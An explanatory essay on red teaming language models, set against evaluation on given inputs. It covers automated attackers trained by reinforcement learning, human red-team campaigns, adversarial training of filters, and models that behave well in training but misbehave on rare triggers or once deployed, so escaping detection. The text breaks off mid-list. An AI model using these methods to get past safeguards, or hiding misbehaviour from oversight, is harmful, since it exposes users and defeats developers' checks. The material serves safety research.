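# Red teaming of AI systems, and how searching for bad inputs differs from judging answers to given inputs

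## Finding inputs that cause failures and judging answers to given inputs

Red teaming of an AI system is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs on which the system behaves badly, such as a request that gets a chatbot to swear. The name comes from military exercises in which one group, the red team, plays the enemy. In AI, a tester writes a request, looks at what the model does, changes the request and tries again until something goes wrong or time runs out.

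In much other AI testing, the tester takes existing requests, from a fixed list of exam questions or from real users' messages, and judges whether the model's answers are right. Nobody chose these requests to make the model fail, and the work is in judging the answers. Checking a sum is easy, but checking a legal opinion or a thousand lines of code may take an expert a day, and the expert may still miss a mistake.

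A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. People still confuse them, partly because both are called safety testing and partly because both may use one AI model to test another.

### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose a passenger asks a railway company's chatbot, "My train was 70 minutes late. What do I get back?" This message is the input, and the chatbot's reply, "Half your fare", is the output. A failure is an input together with an output that is bad by a stated standard. This is a failure because the company's rules entitle passengers to a full refund after an hour's delay. The judge is whoever or whatever applies the standard, which may be a clerk, a classifier (a program that sorts replies into good and bad) or a second language model. The input distribution is the range of messages that passengers send and how often they send each one. Many ask about refunds,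 fewer ask about bicycles, and very rarely someone claims to be the managing director and asks for free tickets.

Two numbers describe how badly such a system does. One is the average loss:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(x, f(x))\big]$$

The letter $f$ stands for the model under test, the target model; $x$ is an input and $f(x)$ the model's output for it. $L$, the loss, is a number that grows as the output gets worse. $D$ is the input distribution, $x \sim D$ means that $x$ comes out of $D$ at random, common messages more often than rare ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. The other number is the worst loss:

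$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in X} L(x, f(x))$$

$X$ is the set of all inputs the system accepts, and $\max$ gives the largest loss in that set, however rarely anyone sends the input that causes it.

Often the only thing of interest is whether an output fails, and then $L$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The average loss becomes the failure rate. The worst loss becomes 1 if a failing input exists anywhere in $X$, and 0 if none does. (Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same message can fail on Monday and pass on Tuesday. In that case $L$ has to stand for the share of replies to $x$ that fail, and the worst loss is that share for the most dangerous input.)

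Machine learning mostly minimizes average loss. The online tutorial *Regularization-Based Robust Training* describes standard training as a search for the model settings with the smallest average loss over a distribution of examples, which doesn't address inputs that somebody has tampered with. The worst loss is far harder to find because $X$, the set of possible inputs, is enormous. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different strings of twenty words. A low worst loss would guarantee a low average for every distribution over $X$, but a model with a low average loss can still have a very high loss on some inputs.

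Red teaming tries to find the worst loss. Judging is needed for both the worst loss and the average, because both formulas contain $L$, which the judge has to supply. If the judge mistakes bad answers for good ones, both numbers come out too low, however the tester found the inputs.

### A rare failure and a hidden one

Say that the railway's chatbot fails on one message in a million, by printing another passenger's home address. Before launch the company tries it on 10,000 messages taken at random from the distribution it expects. The chance that all of them pass is

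$$(1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99,$$

so about 99 times in 100 the test comes back clean.

A test run with no failures gives the company an upper bound on the failure rate, though it may be higher than the company hoped. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent tests show no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, since $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. Statisticians therefore use the rule of thumb that zero failures in $n$ tests bounds the rate at about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the chatbot's real rate. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need 3 million tests without a failure, which would take a clerk judging one reply a minute about 25 working years. The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the test messages,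 so it no longer holds if passengers start writing about other things.

Then the chatbot goes live and answers 100 million messages. At one failure in a million, about 100 passengers see somebody else's address.

Random testing was unlikely to catch this without those millions of tests, though forecasting methods that extrapolate from near-misses can make a small test more informative. A red teamer has a better chance because she doesn't have to sample from $D$. If she suspects that the leak involves shared bookings, she can write only messages about shared bookings. One hit proves that a failing input exists, but it doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, because she didn't choose inputs at their ordinary frequencies. If she finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on her effort and imagination.

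The chatbot could instead have a fault that readers miss. In a fifth of its answers, all about journeys with several tickets, it fluently cites the correct rule but applies it to the wrong leg. Bad inputs are easy to come by. Of twenty messages picked at random, four will fail on average, and the chance that all twenty answers are correct is about 1%. But the clerk who checks the replies marks every one as correct, so the company records a failure rate of zero. Testing ten thousand more messages would not change that figure, and neither would hiring a gifted red teamer, because she too would have to recognise the error when she saw it.

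Better judging would change the measured failure rate. Suppose the clerk catches a share $s$ of the real errors and never objects to a good answer. The measured failure rate is $0.2 \times s$. For the same chatbot and messages, a clerk who catches one error in ten reports a rate of 2%, and one who catches six in ten reports 12%. One way to raise $s$ is to give the clerk a critique, a statement that points to a specific flaw in a given output ("the delay was on the second ticket, and this refund is for the first"). Checking a claim like that takes a minute, while finding the flaw alone might take an hour. Critiques are part of a wider effort that researchers call scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI outputs that people cannot reliably judge unaided.

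Detecting the address leak requires something different of a judge, a very low rate of false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one good reply in a thousand would raise about 100,000 false alarms over those 100 million messages, which contain only 100 real leaks.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a hundred failures matter depends on how much harm a single failure does. A hundred wrong refunds are a nuisance, but the company can correct them next month. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* uses this distinction to divide the field of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour over a long period then matters, where "long" means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

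Under this definition, developers can train on the decisions that come up and need not guess the tricky ones in advance. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs restores its performance. Because each mistake does little harm, the total harm in the meantime is also small.

Christiano also gives a formal version. The system makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one output can change the expected value of the future, provided the system behaves well from then on, and let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, between collecting data and putting a model trained on it to work. The goal is a total value that falls short of a perfectly aligned system's by no more than

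$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T}),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "up to a constant factor". The square root does the work. If the number of decisions grows from 10,000 to a million, the permitted shortfall grows only tenfold, so the shortfall per decision drops to a tenth of what it was. But if one output can do irreparable damage, $\rho$ is huge and the bound is worthless. Christiano accordingly counts it as meaningful only when $\rho k$ is small beside the total value at stake.

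Christiano acknowledges two gaps in the argument. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form for convex losses, which have a simple bowl shape, but neural networks don't have convex losses. For neural networks, he offers heuristic arguments and says that the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with them. The derivation also assumes that somebody can compute the value of each decision exactly, which nobody can do, partly because some feedback takes years to arrive. This second gap is the hard part of the low-stakes problem because it requires telling good outputs from bad ones. Low-stakes decisions can still cause harm. Christiano writes that even in a world full of safeguards against sudden change, things could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". A commenter on the post has since said that the low-stakes half of alignment is mostly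 solved, but cited no measurement.

Solving the problem of judging answers to given inputs would guarantee only that failures are a small proportion of outputs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes one such guarantee: if training rewards the right behaviour and explores enough of it, and the model does not deliberately underperform during training, there is an upper limit on the share of its outputs that are misaligned. That would be enough for refunds, but even a limit of one in a million would still allow the hundred addresses to be leaked.

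Christiano called the other half "handling catastrophes" and admitted that he did not quite know how to formulate it. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, took up that half. The conference slides for *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where the aim is good average-case performance, from high-stakes settings, where the aim is to avoid worst-case failures. For high-stakes settings, the researchers proposed adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. They tried it on a filter meant to keep injuries out of machine-written stories.

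Unlike Christiano's split, Redwood's separates tasks that are hard to oversee from tasks with high stakes, so that each side has only one of the two difficulties. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained the reasoning in the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* and credited the breakdown to Christiano. Oversight is hard because people want powerful AI to do things they cannot do themselves and often cannot evaluate. His interviewer gave the example of a company that hires a robot as chief executive and has to reward it for decisions that help long-run profit, when the board can neither make those decisions nor tell which ones were good.

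For the high-stakes side, Ziegler asked his listeners to imagine that problem solved, so that developers have a perfect signal for everything they see in training. The signal may still be too expensive to run all the time once the system is in use, perhaps because it means consulting many people about each action, so the model has to get things right on its own, always or almost always. He described two ways a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim could go undetected. It could misbehave only after a striking change in its inputs shows that it is no longer in training. Or, like the one-in-a-million chatbot, it could misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never reveal it but wide use probably would.

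Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. Ziegler said that a perfect training signal does not rule out rare catastrophes, and that a poor signal encourages a model to fool whatever oversight there is. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which also borrows from Christiano, combines both demands in one standard. A model should meet a minimum level of acceptable behavior on every input, and it should earn a high reward on average for the quality of its work above that minimum.

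### Two meanings of "adversary"

Both lines of work use adversaries, which makes the shared vocabulary misleading. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that has introduced many newcomers to the field, taught them together. BlueDot's page for the unit, *Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight*, lists readings on model-written critiques, debate between models, and using one language model to red-team another. An older syllabus, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, had critiques and automated red teaming in week four and debate in week five, grouped with methods for breaking hard tasks into easier ones.

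The course distinguished debate from adversarial training by what the adversary attacks. In a debate, the question is given, and one AI looks for problems in another AI's answer while a person decides who is right. In adversarial training, an AI succeeds by finding inputs on which another AI will behave poorly.

*AGISF*, Wang's participant notes from March 2023, records an assumption behind each approach. Debate needs truthful arguments to be more persuasive than false ones. If judges prefer arguments that flatter their beliefs, or cannot follow the dispute even in its simplest form, a skilled liar wins and the method rewards lying. The search for inputs that cause failures needs adversaries that can produce realistic inputs even for complex real-world tasks. For example, to learn how an assistant behaves with full access to a company's mailbox, a tester has to supply a mailbox containing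 years of plausible messages. A model that can tell the mailbox is fake may behave differently from one that cannot.

Some failing inputs may be impossible to find in practice. The AXRP transcript quotes an extreme case from Redwood's paper, in which a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of digital fingerprint, begins with eighty zeros in binary. About one input in $10^{24}$ qualifies. Someone who studied the model's internals might discover the failure and still be unable to find an input that triggers it with any ordinary amount of trying. The model's worst-case loss is as high as possible, but a red team that tests it by typing in messages would report no failures.

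The two assumptions are largely unrelated, so evidence that people judge debates well is not evidence that anyone can build a convincing fake mailbox.

### Small changes and unrestricted inputs

The older research on adversarial examples put a tight fence around the search. An attacker takes a photograph of a panda, alters each pixel by an amount too small for the eye, and the classifier calls it a gibbon. The formula for training against such attacks, which *Regularization-Based Robust Training* credits to Madry and colleagues, is a cross between the two quantities above:

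$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable settings, $y$ is the correct label for the picture $x$, and $\delta$ is the alteration. The condition $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ limits the size of the alteration, measured in one of several standard ways, to a small value $\epsilon$. The loss takes the label as its second argument because every picture comes with a known right answer. The inner part finds the worst small alteration of each picture, and the outer part averages over ordinary pictures. The formula therefore covers the worst case only among inputs close to pictures that nobody chose to cause trouble.

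An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that causes misbehaviour, whether or not it resembles anything in the training data. Nearly all red teaming of chatbots looks for such inputs. A tester may write a play, switch to Portuguese or invent an emergency. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler said Redwood's project differed from academic practice in two ways. First, the team wanted to avoid a particular kind of behaviour on every input, whereas academic studies usually require a classifier to make no mistakes when an input is changed imperceptibly. Second, the team wanted greater reliability, with as many nines after the decimal point as it could get. He roughly recalled that a typical academic result was around 50% robustness on a standard set of small images.

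Attacks are harder to score when testers can use any input, rather than only small changes to an existing one. A picture of a panda with slightly altered pixels still shows a panda, so the right answer carries over from the original and a computer can score the attack without human help. A new message to a chatbot comes with no right answer, so someone has to read each reply and decide whether it is a failure. Even testers who care only about the worst case therefore depend on the quality of their judging.

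### Unfamiliar inputs from ordinary users

Red teaming and ordinary evaluation can both use strange or familiar inputs, so the strangeness of the inputs doesn't distinguish them. Red teamers often choose inputs outside the training distribution because models tend to be weak there, but real users send such inputs too. When the railway introduces a new kind of ticket, thousands of passengers who aren't trying to make the chatbot fail ask about it the same morning, and the chatbot has seen nothing like it in training. Conversely, a red teamer may get her best result with a plain question about a refund, which she picked because she guessed that the chatbot confuses two similar fares.

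The strict difference is who chooses the input, and why. Familiarity is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur:

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| **Sent for its own sake** | A passenger asks about a late train | A passenger asks about a ticket that went on sale today |
| **Chosen to cause a failure** | A tester asks about two fares she expects the chatbot to confuse | A tester pastes in a forged staff notice that promises free travel |

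*Robust Learning* (Wong, 2022), a set of university lecture notes, makes the same distinction. It classifies adversarial training under worst-case robustness and out-of-distribution robustness under the average case. In the notation above, when passengers ask about the new ticket, the distribution of messages changes from $D$ to $D'$. The company still wants an average, now over messages from $D'$, and it can estimate that average without an adversary by sampling the new messages and judging the replies.

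Some cases involve both searching and judging. A user who tries to trick a chatbot is searching for failures, but when the company later reads the log, his messages are given inputs and the company only has to judge the replies. Developers also collect attacks that worked on an older model and keep them as a fixed test. A score on such a test does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the messages are not a sample of ordinary use. It is also a poor guide to the worst case, since the attacks were not adapted to the model being tested.

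Current guidance to developers mostly follows this distinction. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page in its developer documentation, advises using evals (its word for routine evaluations) to measure whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming to probe its behaviour under "adversarial, abusive, or unexpected inputs". It adds that mature programmes often use both, since red teaming can expose misuse and high-risk interactions that ordinary quality testing may miss. The word "unexpected" blurs the line a little. A question about this morning's new ticket is also unexpected, and a company that left all such questions to its red team would learn that the chatbot can get them wrong, but not how often.

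## A language model that writes test questions for another

In 2016 Microsoft took down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the one these users found. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at Google's DeepMind took Tay as a warning about handwritten tests. Such tests are expensive, which limits their number, and they cover only what their writers thought of. The researchers had a language model write the tests instead, in the first large automated search for a chatbot's failures.

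### The loop

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot that DeepMind made from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To set a polite and inclusive tone, DeepMind put a hand-written text, called a prompt, before each conversation. The red model, which wrote the questions, was also Gopher but had a different prompt.

In each round of the search, the red model writes a question $x$ and the chatbot gives a reply $y$. A classifier takes both and returns $r(x,y)$, its estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. A program records the question as a failure if that estimate is at least one half. The classifier was a much smaller Gopher model that the researchers had trained on conversations labeled by people. The search uses only the chatbot's replies, so it also works on a system whose internals the tester cannot see.

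A tester can set the classifier to flag anything doubtful, so that it misses few bad replies, and then have people read the flagged replies. Perez and colleagues recommend such a check because classifiers of offensive text make many mistakes, but the percentages they report come from the classifier alone.

The researchers also wanted ordinary, grammatical questions. Earlier programs had found inputs that made language models misbehave, but many were scrambled strings of words that no user would type, and they did little to explain why the model failed.

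### Four ways to write a question

Zero-shot prompting is the simplest method and involves no optimisation. The researchers gave the red model the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask a person, let it continue, and cut each question off at the first question mark. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. They did not prompt it for nasty questions, and most of the results were small talk about work, school, family and hobbies, but the chatbot still gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the 500,000 (3.7%).

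Few-shot prompting adds five of those earlier questions to the list as examples for the red model to imitate. The researchers picked the examples at random but favoured questions that had drawn offensive replies, choosing a question with score $r$ with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $T$ was 0.1. A question with a score of 1, whose reply was certainly offensive, was therefore $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0, whose reply certainly was not. This method does not change the red model's parameters.

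For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the red model on the zero-shot questions that had caused failures, so that it would be more likely to generate similar ones. They went through the data only once, because further passes might have taught the model to repeat the same questions.

Under reinforcement learning, the red model writes a question, receives a reward based on how offensive the classifier rates the reply, and shifts towards questions that score higher. The reward was $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply is offensive, so it keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain. Without a constraint, such training tends to end with the model repeating a single successful question. To prevent this, the researchers started from the fine-tuned model and added a penalty for drifting away from it, testing three penalty strengths.

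The effect of the penalty is clearest in the idealised case where training reaches its optimum. A standard result then gives the probability of each question as

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of questions before this training, $R(x)$ is the average reward for question $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. If $\beta$ is very large, the red model keeps writing the questions it wrote before this training, and the share of bad replies is an average loss over those questions. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the question with the highest reward, and the method becomes a search for the worst loss. A tester can set $\beta$ to choose a point between the average loss and the worst loss.

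### Hit rate against variety

To compare the methods, the researchers took 2,598 questions from each. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, a score for how closely a question's wording matches the most similar of 1,000 others from the same method. A lower score means more variety. The last row of the table comes from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, for which people were paid to try to make chatbots say offensive things.

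| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
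| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The red model produced little besides questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because those drew unpleasant answers. Most of the hits behind the 42.3% hit rate, the highest in the table, therefore repeat the same discovery. A developer who wants to know how many different things are wrong would learn more from the questions with a 3.7% hit rate.

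The same chatbot has a failure rate of 4% or 42%, depending on how the questions are generated, and neither figure measures its failure rate with real users. The zero-shot run is closest to ordinary random testing because it samples from a fixed distribution, but nobody knows how closely that distribution resembles what users send. Perez and colleagues treat a run that finds no failures as evidence of low risk only on the questions tested.

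The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning with the strong penalty matches human adversaries in both difficulty and variety. The numbers in the table support this, but the people were at a disadvantage. They had written their questions for other chatbots and could not adapt to Gopher, whereas the red model had trained against it. The comparison also used only the opening question of each human conversation, although a person trying to provoke a chatbot may well do so gradually. The last row therefore measures how Gopher does on a set of old attacks, and a live human attacker might have scored higher.

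Variety does not always fall as the hit rate rises. The researchers also tried a red model with only 7 billion parameters. They raised its hit rate from 4.3% to 13.4% by favouring successful examples more and more strongly in few-shot prompting, while Self-BLEU barely moved, from 32.5 to 33.7. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, about the same as for questions written by the paid people. An insulting question is more likely to get an insulting reply, but a developer may care less about that failure than about a rude answer to a polite question.

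The plain zero-shot method looks better at finding failures on polite questions than its hit rate suggests. About five in six of the failures it found came from questions that the classifier labeled harmless, compared with roughly one in four for the human questions. A user with no bad intentions could have asked most of the zero-shot questions that led to failures.

A large set of failures also shows patterns that would be hard to see in a few. The researchers sorted the 18,000 zero-shot failures into 100 clusters of similar questions. In one cluster the chatbot went along with the idea of a day without rules or consequences, and in others it answered personal questions with vulgarities. The researchers then looked for the phrases most common in offensive replies. One was a joke about dyslexia, which they found 546 times in Gopher's training data, so a developer could remove it before training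 the next model. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the human dataset.

### Leaks and unequal treatment

A tester can use the same loop to find another kind of failure by changing the prompt or the judge. To look for leaked training data, the researchers kept the half-million questions and their replies but replaced the classifier with a program that searched the replies for thirteen consecutive words from a training document. It found 1,709 replies with a match. In 821 of them, the passage occurred only once in the training data, which suggests that a text doesn't have to be famous or widely copied for the model to repeat it. In one reply, the chatbot presented the favourite books from somebody's blog as its own favourites.

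The red model wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and as many for each of three other kinds of personal information. The chatbot gave a phone number in 3,206 replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 appeared in the training data, including about 200 helplines. The chatbot gave one hospital's number as its own. Seventy-two numbers appeared in the training data exactly once, and some of these were real people's mobile numbers. The chatbot also gave 749 email addresses from the training data and 32 US Social Security numbers, of which 31 looked fake and one may have been real. Only one reply contained a home address, "1234 main street", which the chatbot had apparently made up.

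These tests depended on access to the training data, which outsiders lack. An outsider who gets a phone number out of a chatbot can't easily tell whether it is real or invented, but the developer can search for it in that data.

Unequal treatment of groups is harder to test because no single reply shows it. A chatbot that is rude about one group may be rude about every group. The researchers had the red model write names of groups and question templates with a blank for the name. They then put 918 groups into the blanks and compared the share of offensive replies for each group. The chatbot spoke well of Jains and Sufi Muslims and often spoke offensively about white men and other majority groups. The researchers attributed this to its prompt, which seemed to make it favour minorities whose values matched those in the prompt. Having a model write the list brings in groups that developers would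 not have thought of, though some, such as "Gnomes", were useless.

This test combines both kinds of testing. The search produces the groups and the templates, but the result is a difference between averages, as in ordinary evaluation. That result holds only for the hostile questions in the templates.

The researchers also had the red model hold conversations of up to sixteen turns, a simple forerunner of later automated auditors. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversations went on. Once the chatbot had given an offensive reply, it was more likely to give another, so the researchers advised ending such conversations early.

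### Attacking a copy of itself

Gopher was deliberately used as both attacker and target. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the work, explained why in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2022 AXRP interview with Daniel Filan. Filan raised a common worry, that a good adversary has to know a lot about the particular model it attacks. Irving answered that if the two are the same model, the attacker has that knowledge automatically, provided the model has some grasp of its own features. In the email tests, for example, the red model asked for the address of a specific organisation, which the target had memorised. A red model with different training data might never have produced the organisation's name.

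Filan then asked whether a different attacker did worse. Irving said the team had not tried Chinchilla, DeepMind's next model, because it was too similar to Gopher for the result to be surprising. The closest test was the 7-billion-parameter red model, which caused slightly more failures than the full-sized one with zero-shot prompting. This shows that an attacker can be much smaller than its target, but both models belonged to the same family, so it doesn't show whether an attacker from a different family would work. Irving wanted future work to use many different models for variety, each attacking itself and the others.

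He also thought that unreliability matters less in an attacker than in an assistant. A tester can throw away useless questions, even if most of them are useless, but a user who asks an assistant one question needs a good answer.

Irving's larger interest was debate between models, which relies on self-play. Programs learn chess this way, by playing against themselves, so that each side improves as the other does. He called the red-teaming work a "very primitive" example of self-play, because only the attacker learned while the target stayed frozen. Debate resembles red teaming only in how the models are trained, since a debater doesn't choose the question. Irving regards both as ways for models to criticise themselves, and told Filan he was fairly confident that future systems would do so in some form.

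### What human red teams add

Later in 2022, Anthropic, another AI laboratory, reported a much larger human campaign. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States through online job platforms and collected 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, on a topic the worker chose. The worker picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end. The researchers left "harmful" undefined, so the workers had to decide for themselves what was harmful while they searched for attacks.

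Most workers earned between \$7.50 and \$9.50 for a set of five conversations, or less than \$2 an attack. At that rate, half a million attempts, the size of DeepMind's zero-shot run, would cost at least \$750,000. Hiring more people also does not guarantee variety. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects what they thought to try.

The workers attacked four types of model, each in three sizes, without knowing which they had been given. One was a plain language model. Another had a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. A third generated sixteen replies and showed the worker the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained on human preferences through reinforcement learning and was the only type that became harder to attack at larger sizes. The type that chose among sixteen replies was the hardest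 to attack at every size, partly because it tended to give evasive answers.

The workers did not find the prompted model significantly harder to attack than the plain model, although Anthropic's earlier tests on fixed inputs had shown the same kind of prompt to be an effective safeguard. A prompt may improve the replies to a fixed list of questions and still fail against a person who reads each reply and tries something else. A developer with only the earlier tests would have overestimated how well the prompt protects against determined users.

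Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise their workers had, whereas OpenAI has recruited specialists. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes campaigns going back to the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company first decides which risks matter for a given model, then looks for people who know about them. It prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for the language model GPT-4, and disinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Scientists tested whether the o1 models could plan biological experiments, which a crowdworker could hardly have judged.

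Some of the findings were failures nobody had been looking for. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. An automated search using a classifier for offensive text would not have flagged any of those replies. Perez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness; for example, a hate-speech classifier does not detect misinformation. A human tester can notice that something is wrong before anyone has written a rule against it, which may be the strongest reason to keep people in the search.

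Testers' findings also depend on which version they get. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what the technology can do, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. Testing the finished product shows what users encounter, but by then they are already using it. OpenAI has given testers various versions, with open-ended instructions for finding new risks and prescribed topics for more structured work. It also has people write the first attacks by hand and models produce many more like them.

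### A red-teaming model for new goals

Researchers later tried to keep the hit rate of automated searches high without losing variety. Some added a reward for attacks that differ from one another, and others collected tactics from real users' conversations. Most still used a classifier of harmful content to decide whether an attack had succeeded, so they found the kinds of failure that the classifier could detect. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA aimed to train a red model that would take any goal in plain words, including goals absent from its training.

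For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a list of questions for deciding whether a reply achieves the goal. A small model, Qwen3-8B, receives the goal with one example and one disguise and writes an attack. The target replies, and a judge model uses the questions to decide whether the attack succeeded. A successful attack receives a reward of 1 and a failed one 0, while a badly formatted output incurs a penalty of 0.2. Reinforcement learning then trains the small model, as it did Gopher's attacker, but here the reward depends on whether the reply achieves the stated goal.

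The fifteen training goals were mostly about offensive speech, such as insults, slurs and threats. The goals held back for testing were mostly about code, such as getting the target to write malware or programs that import nonexistent software packages. An attacker could later publish a package under the invented name.

On the training goals, the best red model succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 34% for the same small model before training. On the new goals, it succeeded in 29%, compared with 21% before training. Some of what it learned therefore carried over, but the gain was much smaller. A language model judged the attempts on the training goals, while pattern-matching programs judged those on the new goals, so success rates can be reliably compared only within each set of goals.

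Another version reached 38% on the new goals, but the researchers had chosen the 29% version in advance by its results on familiar goals. A tester facing a new kind of failure would have to choose the same way, so 29% is the fairer estimate. All these figures come from single training runs against small open models. For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero before and after training because the generated instructions no longer described what the pattern-matching programs checked for.

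The 38% version trained against Qwen3-8B, a copy of the model it started from, while the 29% version trained against Google's Gemma. That fits Irving's idea about copies, but Qwen3-8B may have been a better model to train against for other reasons. Each version was also trained only once, so the gap could be due to chance.

Successful attacks from the best models trained with reinforcement learning were slightly less varied than those from the untrained model. Among the trained models, however, those that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks, and none repeated a single theme the way Gopher did with invisibility. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the many examples and disguises kept the model from settling on one trick. When they trained on a single goal instead, with a pattern-matching program as the judge, the attacks were simpler and the model more often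 exploited gaps in the program. An extra reward for variety raised both variety and success on new goals in one set-up, but training collapsed when they added it to the settings that had worked best without it.

### From search to fixed test

After a search, the developer has a collection of inputs known to cause trouble, and these are worth keeping. OpenAI asks its testers to record each prompt and reply in a set format, with a category and a level of risk, partly so that the company can add good attacks to its regular safety tests. Ahmad and colleagues explain that if a model should refuse a certain kind of request, such a test can check that later versions still refuse it. The test is easy to repeat and uses the same questions for every version, which a new search would not guarantee.

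By then the search has become an evaluation on given inputs. The human attacks in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset were already a fixed set of inputs when DeepMind used them to train the classifier, to compare human attacks with the red model's, and to supply examples for the templates about groups. Anthropic released its 38,961 attacks for similar purposes, including building classifiers and automated attackers, and had already used some of them to make its own models safer.

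That last use makes a fixed test less informative over time. When developers train a model on known attacks, or on others like them, its score on those attacks improves whether or not it has become safer against new ones. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that safety training can push scores on standard tests close to the maximum and give developers a false sense of security while people keep inventing new ways around the safeguards.

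The questions about invisibility show that a chatbot's score can improve a lot with little repair to the chatbot. If DeepMind had kept the questions from the weak-penalty run as a fixed test, and had then given its chatbot a stock answer to any question containing the word "invisible", the share of offensive replies would have fallen from 42% to at most 22%, because 78% of the questions contain that word. The chatbot would still have played along when a user asked what it would do on a day without rules.

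## Safety filters measured on ordinary text and under attack

A developer who has collected a model's failures can use them to train the model as well as test it. The developer hopes this adversarial training will also stop the model from failing on similar inputs that nobody has tried yet. A better score on the old attacks doesn't show that, so the developer has to have attackers try again and measure how long they take to find a new failure. Redwood Research did this in 2022 with a filter for stories, and Anthropic has since done it with filters for its chatbot, Claude. Both also tested their filters on ordinary text, where the results were very different from those under attack.

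### An injury filter for fan fiction

In Redwood's task, a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a physical injury to any character. Ziegler and colleagues left the writing model unchanged and trained a much smaller one, a classifier with 304 million parameters, to read all four sentences and estimate the probability that the last one added an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, until one passed.

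The researchers used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because they wanted failures that a contractor could recognise without special training but that no simple program could detect. For example, "he never woke up" can imply an injury without containing a word for one.

A lower threshold lets fewer injuries through but rejects more harmless sentences. To keep the stories readable, the researchers had contractors compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. If filtering did not reduce quality, the filtered sentences would win 50% of the comparisons. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they would still win at least 48%, with a margin for sampling error. That threshold was about 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence with more than about a 1-in-500 estimated chance of an injury. The filter rejected over half of the writing model's sentences, but readers hardly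 noticed because the model could always write another.

About 2.4% of ordinary snippets contained an injury. Redwood estimated that filtering with the strict threshold and no adversarial training reduced this to about 0.003%.

The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit any injurious snippet that scored below 5%. Because they saw the score itself, they could tell whether a change was bringing them closer. This gave 1,492 training examples.
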